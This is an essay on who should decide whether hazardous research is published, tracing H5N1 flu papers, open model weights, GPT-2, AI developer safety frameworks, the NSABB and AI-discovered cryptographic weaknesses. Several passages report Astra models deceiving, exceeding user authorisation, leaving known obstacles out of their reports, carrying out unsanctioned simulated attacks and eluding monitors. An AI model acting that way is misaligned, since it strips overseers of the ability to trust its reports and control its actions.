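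The directive recognizes only classified and unrestricted research, and neither category suited the H5N1 papers. Nobody had classified the research, so the directive left the authors free to publish. Classifying it would have shut out most of the foreign health officials who tracked the virus. The NSABB wanted a middle option, redaction with restricted access, which the directive does not provide for. Defenders of the directive can reply that it was right to leave out a middle category, because officials could use one to suppress research without formally classifying it. *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* (Kraemer and Gostin, 2012) gives some support for this. It found that government grants increasingly restricted "controlled unclassified information" and that agencies applied such labels inconsistently.

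The US Constitution adds a second obstacle. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of penalising them afterwards, because the public never hears the idea at all. Kraemer and Gostin describe three cases that bear on hazardous research:

- In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to let President Nixon stop newspapers from printing classified material, holding that a vague appeal to "security" was not enough.
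- In 1979 the Department of Energy did win an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine with an article about building a hydrogen bomb, although the information was already public. The injunction ended when the article appeared elsewhere.
- In 1991 Stanford University challenged a contract clause that required NIH's approval before it published preliminary findings on artificial hearts. The court ruled that federally funded research, especially at universities, should be free of prior restraint.

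The NSABB's advice was lawful because it was only a request. If the government had forced the journals to comply or threatened the researchers' funding, it might have violated the First Amendment. But the Supreme Court has upheld some conditions on public funding, so the law does not entirely favor publication. For Kraemer and Gostin, the main questions are whether the information poses a genuine security risk and whether the restraint is the least restrictive option.

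These doubts concern what a government may compel, and they don't settle what an editor or scientist should print. Kraemer and Gostin themselves thought the NSABB's voluntary process looked reasonable. *Great Expectations*, a philosophical paper, goes further and argues that appeals to scientific freedom were not enough to rule out censorship in the H5N1 case.

### Open weights

Directive 189 excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it gives little support to the argument that an AI company should publish its model. The case for open weights relies more on what people outside the company can do with them. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations made that case in a letter to US policymakers (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI signed soon afterwards, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories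 (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026).

Open weights let researchers examine and modify a model without the developer's permission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to Chinese models, many of which are open, would be a "big problem for doing research". The letter, as summarised in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), argues that open weights also help safety because many independent teams can find weaknesses and develop safeguards. It adds that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

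Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its model weights closed, has argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. This weakens the comparison with ordinary scientific criticism. If an outside team finds a flaw, the developer can repair its next model, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep using the old one. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Restricted access could serve some researchers and defenders, but the company would choose who examines the model. Small organisations that need protection but would never apply for access would probably be missed.

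The other main argument is about power. According to the letter, if only a few companies control advanced AI, a failure at one of them could affect everyone who depends on it, and the economic benefits could stay in few hands. Open weights make it easier to change supplier or run a model independently. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, argues that openness gives people more agency over AI. However, if no company can control who uses a model, none can cut off someone who abuses it. This hardly matters for a model that can do little damage, and competition is a good reason to release one. But if a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, lower prices for millions of customers would not answer the objection of the people who might be killed.

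Some advocates think the warnings serve the companies that issue them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who see a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules written for safety end up protecting the largest firms. This is plausible, because a safety rule that open models cannot satisfy would remove competitors of the companies that sell access to closed ones. At the time of the Axios report, though, the United States had no detailed safety standards for AI models, so the charge concerned rules that did not yet exist. The risk of capture is a good reason to check who drafts such rules and whether they become stricter as the hazard grows. It does not show that a particular model is safe to release, because a rule can favour incumbents and still prevent harm. Some of the world's largest companies also signed the letter, so the dispute does not simply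 divide small firms from large ones. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, criticises both camps on that ground.

### Never, or hardly ever

Few of these people would publish everything. Palese comes closest, but he and Wang spent much of their article arguing that H5N1 was less deadly than people thought and that the 1918 virus was useless to terrorists, which would not matter to someone who would never withhold a result. The best argument for an absolute rule is that exceptions spread. Kraemer and Gostin note that officials often classify material unnecessarily and that challenges to their decisions seldom succeed. A rule without exceptions would give officials no such discretion, but it would also require a journal to print instructions that let one person start a pandemic.

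Most defenders of openness accept that some results may be withheld, but they set a very high bar for doing so. Fouchier left some details out of his Malta lecture and followed the NSABB's advice while disagreeing with it. Directive 189 allows classification. The NSABB's March 2012 wording, which has two exceptions to unrestricted communication, also sets a high bar. Under it, doubts about a paper's benefits are not enough to withhold it; someone has to establish a serious danger first. The board's January reasoning, that the harm exceeded the benefits, set a much lower bar if read literally, since even a modest danger could outweigh small benefits.

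Setting a high bar for restricting publication did not produce agreement either, because six members still thought Fouchier's paper was too dangerous to publish. The bar is less clear for open weights. The July letter opposes "premature" restrictions, but Xinhua's summary mentions no level of danger at which the signatories would accept restrictions.

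## The view that researchers and developers should decide for themselves

Anyone who accepts that some results are too dangerous to publish has to say who should decide which ones. Many scientists, and most AI companies in practice, would leave that decision to the people who did the work and to the journal or company that would release it.

The main reason to let researchers and developers decide is their expertise. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that only scientists in the same and neighbouring fields are competent to judge a piece of research. He was writing about scientific merit, but judging a hazard takes technical knowledge too. The NSABB's members misunderstood how lethal Fouchier's virus was even after talking to him, and he later corrected them.

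Insiders can also act quickly. On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in a model it was still developing, and it told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By contrast, the NSABB's first and last advice on the H5N1 papers came four months apart.

People also tend to keep rules they helped to write, as the flu researchers did when they observed their own pause for a year. Leaving the decision with scientists keeps it away from politicians. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers drove genetics out of Soviet universities in 1948. Officials with the power to block hazardous papers could also block papers that are merely embarrassing.

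These are good reasons to consult the people who did the work, but less clearly reasons to let those people decide, because knowing how a virus spreads does not make someone an authority on how much risk others should bear.

### Asilomar and the journal editors

Scientists who favor self-regulation usually point to the Asilomar conference. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on their proposals.

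By most accounts scientists kept to the moratorium, so voluntary restraint can work. But the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the meeting dealt with how to do experiments safely, not whether to publish the results. Senator Edward Kennedy called the effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Berg himself, writing in *Nature* in 2008, thought the model would work only if scientists at publicly funded institutions acted before corporate scientists dominated a field.

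Journal editors took up the question of publication after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations in 2001. In January 2003 a group of editors and scientists met in Washington, and the next month *Science*, *Nature* and other journals printed their *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. It committed them to finding ways to review papers that raised security concerns. Under the statement, if an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it.

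The statement left every hard question to individual editors. It set no threshold of harm and named nobody to whom an author or a worried outsider could appeal. It also could not bind journals that had not signed it, so an author could send a rejected paper to another editor.

Editors have hardly ever used the power. The American Society for Microbiology, which began screening before the joint statement, reported that its journals received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. Roughly 300 concerned the most dangerous agents, and editors sent two of those for further review. *Nature*'s publisher later reported flagging 28 of some 74,000 biology manuscripts over several years and rejecting none on security grounds.

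These figures could mean that very few papers are dangerous, but they could just as easily mean that editors and reviewers, who are trained in biology and not in weapons, fail to recognise the dangerous ones. Rejection counts also omit researchers who cut a detail before submitting or never wrote the paper.

In 2005, editorial independence allowed a journal to publish a paper despite the government's objections. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford had written a mathematical analysis of a deliberate poisoning of the milk supply, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish it. HHS had no power to stop publication, but it asked the journal not to go ahead, saying the paper would guide terrorists. Bruce Alberts, who then headed the National Academy of Sciences and later edited *Science* during the H5N1 dispute, postponed publication and met the officials.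 He then published the paper in full, with an editorial arguing that the important facts were already public and that the analysis would help the people who had to protect the food supply.

### The 1918 virus and the new botulinum toxin

The reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus went to the NSABB later that year, shortly before publication. The board favored publishing, but Donald Kennedy, then the editor of *Science*, left little doubt about what would have happened if it had objected. In an editorial called *Better Never Than Late*, he cited Directive 189 and wrote that officials may advise a journal but cannot forbid an unclassified paper because they consider it sensitive. In *The New York Times*, the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called publication of the genome extremely foolish and compared it to publishing the design of a weapon.

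Kennedy was right about the law, so the decision had really rested with the authors, their employers and two editors.

Researchers can choose to withhold hazardous details themselves. In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and Jason Barash of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick infant. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against this one. After consulting federal agencies, the scientists withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until someone had shown that a treatment worked. The journal agreed, although it normally required authors to deposit such sequences in a public database.

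The scientists withheld the sequence because the toxin had no treatment, and they made clear that the redaction would end once there was one. The NSABB's advice on H5N1 had no such condition. The sequence has since become public, and in 2015 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

The danger was smaller than the discoverers had feared. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what they knew, but it also made it harder for other laboratories to find the mistake. A condition for ending secrecy works best when someone besides the discoverer has the material needed to meet it.

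### GPT-2

OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-2, but set a timetable instead of a condition. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only a small version, with 124 million parameters instead of the full 1.5 billion. It also kept back the training code and the web pages it had trained the model on. OpenAI was worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, said it was not sure it had made the right decision, and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

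OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Between releases, it shared the larger versions with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University tested how credible people found the model's writing, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the previous version's 6.72. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

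Meanwhile, others were copying the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and argued that their success showed that many others could do the same.

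In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and hoped that the developers of later models would learn from the experiment. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, which probably explains the lack of misuse better than the staged release does. The delay did produce research on credibility and detection that would otherwise have come after release, if at all. But when OpenAI decided on the last stage of the release, a replica had been public for more than two months, so withholding the model would have achieved little.

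Machine-learning researchers were divided over the GPT-2 decision, but most agreed in principle that research should be checked for harm first. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading conferences, receiving 524 replies from about 3,000 invitations (17%). Some 59% agreed that institutions should review machine-learning research for potential harms before publishing it. The researchers answered in autumn 2019, between the third and fourth GPT-2 releases, so the survey is not a guide to opinion in 2026. Those who replied may also have cared more about the subject than those who didn't. And someone who supports review by institutions could still favor letting each institution review its own work.

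### Safety frameworks as release rules

The largest AI developers now publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, in which they state in advance when they will hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous ability in each of three areas, which are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

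At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company therefore sets the thresholds, tests the model against them, designs the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough.

A developer can also rewrite its own rules. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under its revised rules, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released something similar. The marginal risk of such a release might be small, but the rule makes OpenAI's promise depend on what its least careful competitor does.

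Ambiguous wording is another weakness, because it binds a developer only loosely when the developer interprets its own rules. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, without safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. The watchdog said the framework required these safeguards for a model with that level of hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

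Frameworks can still affect what developers do, though. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 September that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and it would at first give only a small group of testers the most advanced hacking abilities. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first public warning. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but acknowledged that its monitors were less reliable at catching the model misbehaving.

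On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

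OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that a developer will stop itself. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, an ability worth a lot of money. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also addressed the suspicion that the announcement was meant to create excitement, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

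Jackson nevertheless thought it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one deciding. Several scientists who welcomed the decision shared the concern. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached its decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that what OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it.

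The framework's thresholds would not have led an outsider to expect the cancellation, because they measure what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed on how it tended to behave. The framework treats a tendency to deceive as something the safeguards must withstand, so OpenAI was largely free to decide how much deception was too much. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's safety report, which describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI may have had good reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing its successor, but without a published pass mark, an outsider can't tell whether the successor met the same standard or OpenAI changed it.

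An outside test also casts some doubt on the claim that developers know their models best. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date". Jackson reports that less than four weeks after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The two organisations ran different tests, so both findings can be accurate. But a developer that relied only on its own tests would not have learned about the higher attack rate.

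### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that letting each researcher and developer decide alone can lead to too many releases, even if all of them are competent, honest and careful. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a dangerous virus. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, after which the details spread.

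The argument concerns cases where several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too optimistic while others are too pessimistic. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic person favors it, even if all the others think it harmful. The larger the group, the more mistaken its most optimistic member is likely to be.

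For example, suppose ten laboratories hold the same hazardous result, which nobody should release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. To reduce that to 10%, each laboratory would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%.

In 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to keep quiet about experiments bearing on whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. Similarly, Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2, but the Brown students released theirs. Their release did no evident harm, but it shows that one developer's restraint achieves little when others can do the same work.

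Defenders of self-government have several replies. The 65% assumes that the laboratories err independently, but they read the same papers and share many assumptions. If they all made exactly the same mistake, the chance of a release would fall to 10%. The true figure is probably in between. Fewer laboratories may also be able to release the result. Jackson names five leading American AI developers, and with five the figure is 41%. A company that only offers access to a model can also withdraw that access after a mistake.

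Another reply is that caution can also block beneficial results. If any of the ten laboratories could veto a release, and each had the same independent 10% chance of error, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would wrongly block a beneficial result. Requiring a majority avoids both problems. At least six of the ten would wrongly favor a release only about once in 7,000 cases. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think instead of acting on their own judgement alone.

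Researchers could do that without handing the decision to anyone else. They could share their evidence before deciding, or each could set a stricter standard, assuming that they are the optimist. The scientists at Asilomar shared their evidence, and Leahy came close to doing so. Sharing is harder for companies, which would have to show rivals their unreleased work and then trust them not to exploit a delay. Jackson doubts that they would resist the temptation, and expects the developers who are behind to have the strongest incentive to release.

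## The view that an independent expert body should review the decision

Supporters of outside review want experts with no stake in a hazardous result to examine it before publication and recommend what to do with it. Developers might show these experts unreleased work that they wouldn't show to rivals.

Supporters argue partly that self-interest can distort judgments about hazards. Academics may be slow to admit that their work is dangerous and companies quick to say so, while an outside reviewer gains nothing from either mistake. A single reviewer for all laboratories would also counter the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic laboratory could no longer decide alone. But this works only if every laboratory that has the result submits it and accepts the reviewer's decision.

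Outside review can also leave a public record of the reasons for a decision. When the NSABB split over Fouchier's paper in March 2012, it published both groups' reasoning, so anyone can see where they disagreed and compare later cases with it. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra left no such record.

Independent expert reviewers are hard to find, because most of the people who know flu viruses best also work on them. A body's independence also depends on who chooses its members, who writes its agenda and who receives its advice. The NSABB's charters and the dispute over its March 2012 meeting provide an unusually full record of how one such body worked.

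### How the NSABB works

The health secretary appoints the voting members and chooses the chair. Under HHS's *NSABB Charter* (2012), which the secretary signed a few days after the second H5N1 vote, the secretary had to consult the heads of the federal departments that conduct or fund life-science research. Those departments therefore had some say in who would review work they had paid for. Members could not be full-time federal employees. The charter listed possible areas of expertise, including microbiology, bioethics, intelligence, scientific publishing and a "public perspective", but let the secretary decide the mix.

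In 2012 every board member needed a security clearance, which allowed officials to brief the board on classified intelligence. The 2024 charter, as NIH publishes it, does not include this requirement. Neither charter lets the board demand a manuscript. It gives advice when the government asks, so it has no way to obtain a paper that nobody in government is worried about. It read the H5N1 papers only because HHS sent them.

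An NIH employee, the designated federal officer, calls or approves every board meeting, prepares and approves the agenda, and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest. Meetings are open unless the health secretary closes them. When a meeting is closed, the votes are closed too, and the government has to report who the members are, when they met and roughly what they did. The board held a closed meeting in March 2012 that does not appear on NIH's list of its meetings.

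The board's advice goes to the health secretary, the NIH director and other agencies. *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that after the March votes, NIH planned to forward the advice to Collins and Sebelius, and HHS would then take its own recommendation to the rest of the government. The charters don't require any of these officials to follow the advice or to explain why they rejected it.

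### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, one of the six members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought that NIH had used its control of the agenda to get the result it wanted. His six-page letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, was leaked, and *Science*'s news service published it on 13 April 2012. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), he believed that the choice of agenda and speakers "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought the organisers had looked for a way to get the government out of its dilemma when the board needed a careful comparison of risks and benefits.

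Patterson replied on 25 April. NIH gave her letter to a Senate committee that was holding a hearing on the subject, and *Nature* posted it online. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises her answers. (Osterholm directs the university center that publishes CIDRAP News.)

| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody without a stake told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments. The experts who spoke about it did similar research themselves. | The board's own members are impartial experts. They discussed the question at length, and most concluded that the papers did not immediately enable misuse. |
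| Nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance tested the claim that the details would help. | An Agriculture Department official and a WHO assistant director-general represented that work. |
| The classified briefing was one of the least complete he had heard. It ignored irresponsible researchers and some kinds of attacker. | She could not discuss its contents, but several agencies took part, and many members found it "thorough and helpful". |
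| An important group of senior flu experts was missing, although he had tried to get them invited. | NIH received no names from him, and no comments on the draft agenda it sent members on 21 March. |
| The board put off the policy questions until the next manuscript. Fouchier had already told the meeting about a further unpublished result. | The board's task was to assess two revised papers. The government was working on the wider question separately. |

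Patterson had a good answer to some of this. Osterholm had eight days to object to the agenda, and he presented some of the missing information at the meeting himself. The speakers did not persuade everyone, since a third of the members who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's.

His complaint about the lack of disinterested experts was stronger, and Patterson did not really answer it. In December the board had misunderstood how lethal Fouchier's virus was, so its members' general expertise could not replace a specialist with nothing at stake. One of her two surveillance experts came from WHO, whose Geneva meeting had already favored full publication. She also warned that redaction could make the United States appear to be withholding vital information from the countries most at risk. That was one of the majority's main arguments, and she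 was a senior official in the agency that had organized the meeting.

Susan Ehrlich, who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said the letter raised "very valid points". But people outside the board had no transcript to check, and the two letters contradict each other on whether Osterholm had suggested other experts.

### NIH as funder, host and recipient

NIH had funded both H5N1 studies. It also ran the board that reviewed them, and its director was among the officials the board advised. The charters provide for members to withdraw from a vote because of a conflict of interest, but contain no similar provision for NIH.

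NIH had a reason to prefer publication, because if the papers were too dangerous to print, people would ask why it had funded the experiments. But the board advised redaction in December under the same arrangements, so NIH could not dictate the result. If NIH influenced the board at all, it probably did so by choosing the speakers and the questions, as Osterholm alleged. There is no proof of this, but NIH had no good way to disprove it under those arrangements.

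Collins described the board as "an independent expert committee". Its members voted as individuals, but the board had no staff of its own and did not control its agenda.

Keeping the board at NIH has practical advantages, because the agency already knows what it is funding and can raise a problem before a manuscript exists. Congress apparently saw no need to move the board when it made it a legal requirement in December 2022. U.S. Code's *§ 283r. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* requires the health secretary to establish it "acting through the Director of NIH".

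### From reviewing papers to reviewing rules

After November 2012 the board held no listed meeting for almost two years. On a Sunday night in July 2014, NIH emailed nearly half the members that their service was ending and replacements were ready. Begley and Morgan (2014) quote the email, which suggested that this "may come as welcome news!" NIH called the change routine and said that the departing members' terms had been renewed several times. Even if the change was routine, the board lost much of its experience just before its largest assignment.

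In October 2014 the White House began a review of gain-of-function research and made the board its official adviser. NIH hired a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits, the kind of assessment that *Nature* had found missing in 2013. The board reported in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight. It recommended that officials review those studies before funding them, and a 2017 federal policy largely followed this advice.

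The government asked the board to review the rules again in 2020 and 2022. In March 2023, the board's report recommended covering any pathogen that an experiment might make dangerous enough to pose a pandemic threat, even if nobody had previously considered it one. It also proposed ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. A 2024 policy adopted much of this.

Both reviews dealt with general rules, and none of the assignments that NIH lists since 2012 involves judging a particular paper, so American biology has had no regular outside review of publication decisions since the two H5N1 papers. This fits the board's own conclusion that review at the manuscript stage comes too late. The 2012 charter explicitly listed advice on publishing dual-use results among the board's duties, while under the 2024 charter the board only has to consider the "public availability of information"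 when reviewing oversight.

By 2026 the board was barely functioning. The minutes of a February 2022 meeting record 16 voting members (NSABB, 2022). Only five remain, and three of them would be enough for a quorum. All five attended that meeting, so their four-year terms have probably expired unless the secretary renewed them. Under the charter, they can stay until successors arrive. The present charter budgets for the equivalent of 0.2 full-time staff, down from four in the 2012 charter. The last meeting on NIH's list was in November 2024, but the board may have met since, because the list omits at least one closed meeting.

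Even the board's formal status is uncertain, because its 2024 charter was due to expire in April 2026. NIH has announced earlier renewals in the Federal Register, as in *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018). In September 2026 the board's page still carried the 2024 charter and did not mention a renewal. The charter may have lapsed, or NIH may not have updated the page. Either way, the 2022 law still requires the government to have a board.

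*Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says that some research may go ahead only after an "independent third-party review body" finds that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The United States Government describes this body as "public-facing", which would be an improvement on the March 2012 meeting.

The NSABB's last known assignment, on AI in biology, also called for advice on how to share models and datasets, including "decisions around model releases". NIH's page lists no resulting report. Under the July 2026 policy, the White House will convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Officials can do this competently, but their group would not be independent of the government.

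### The attacks Anthropic published in July 2026

AI developers have no equivalent of the NSABB. In 2026 they began finding results that might have needed review by such a body. These were in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and lets computers confirm who they are dealing with. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had developed.

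The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which a computer uses to prove that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes in use today if anyone builds a large enough one. The US standards agency, NIST, was considering HAWK as a future standard. Two rounds of expert review over two years had missed the weakness, which the model found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of breaking a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

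The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full version that the model studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack but still completely impractical. The model took about a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

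Anthropic published both attacks in full. This was an easy decision because nobody had deployed HAWK and the other attack did not threaten AES as used in practice. The company had nevertheless consulted academics about the results' validity and given advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It told HAWK's designers in June, and they helped verify the attack, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI just cracked post quantum* (2026). The designers were good reviewers because they had a strong reason to look for mistakes in an attack on their own work.

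After publication, anyone else could check the results. The next day, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in a blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), that the two results were very different in quality.

Outside reviewers checked whether the attacks worked. Anthropic chose the reviewers and made the decision about publication itself. It acknowledged that a harder case was coming, in which a model would find a weakness that immediately affected systems in use, and said that academia, government and industry would all need to help decide what researchers should do.

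### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Four months later there was still no agreed procedure. In late November, rumors spread that AI companies had made a serious cryptographic discovery. The same weekend, news emerged of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its website advises on "how to disclose a break", whom to tell and how to prepare. It lists 21 cryptographers from universities and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, all serving in a personal capacity.

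Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group on social media. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reports that Weis then described it as "an independent review group", not an Anthropic one, and said he had not meant his post as an announcement. Weis's role in publicizing the group is a reason for it to explain how it began, though his role does not show that Anthropic controls it.

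In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, expected the group to review any cryptographic attack that an AI system discovered. He had no inside information, and the group had promised less. Otto found nothing on its website about how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. The group's only statement was still marked as forthcoming.

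The group's findings might carry more weight abroad than those of the NSABB, a US committee, because the group's website names no government sponsor and its members work in several countries. Four members list a company among their affiliations, and several study the mathematical systems that AI models are now attacking, so they are well qualified but not entirely disinterested, as Osterholm said of the flu experts. A rule on conflicts of interest would help, but the group has not published one. It can also review only what companies choose to share.

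### The findings announced in December

On 30 November *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post with a timeline of that week, quotes the report as saying Chen feared such a discovery could "melt the internet". On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government communications and also breaks foreign codes, told the operators of national security systems to immediately adopt post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that NIST chose for their resistance to quantum computers.

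Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

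The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Their statement mentions no independent reviewer. A week earlier, the CIRG had not said whether its work was related to the rumors. On the public record, no independent body saw the findings before the companies decided to withhold their methods. Someone may have reviewed the findings in confidence, but outsiders cannot credit the decision with a review they don't know about.

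The closest thing to outside confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes him as saying that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". This makes it unlikely that the companies exaggerated the discovery for publicity. But the NSA had briefed his agency, and he was speaking about whether the discovery was real, not whether the companies should publish it.

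The US government is not a neutral reviewer either. An agency that breaks codes can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. int08h recalls that in the 1980s the NSA sought a standing committee to review academic papers on cryptography before publication. In this case it told the people it protects to abandon the older methods, which an agency that wanted to keep using the weakness would not do. Still, its two missions create a conflict similar to NIH's, and because the findings are secret, outsiders again have to trust the result.

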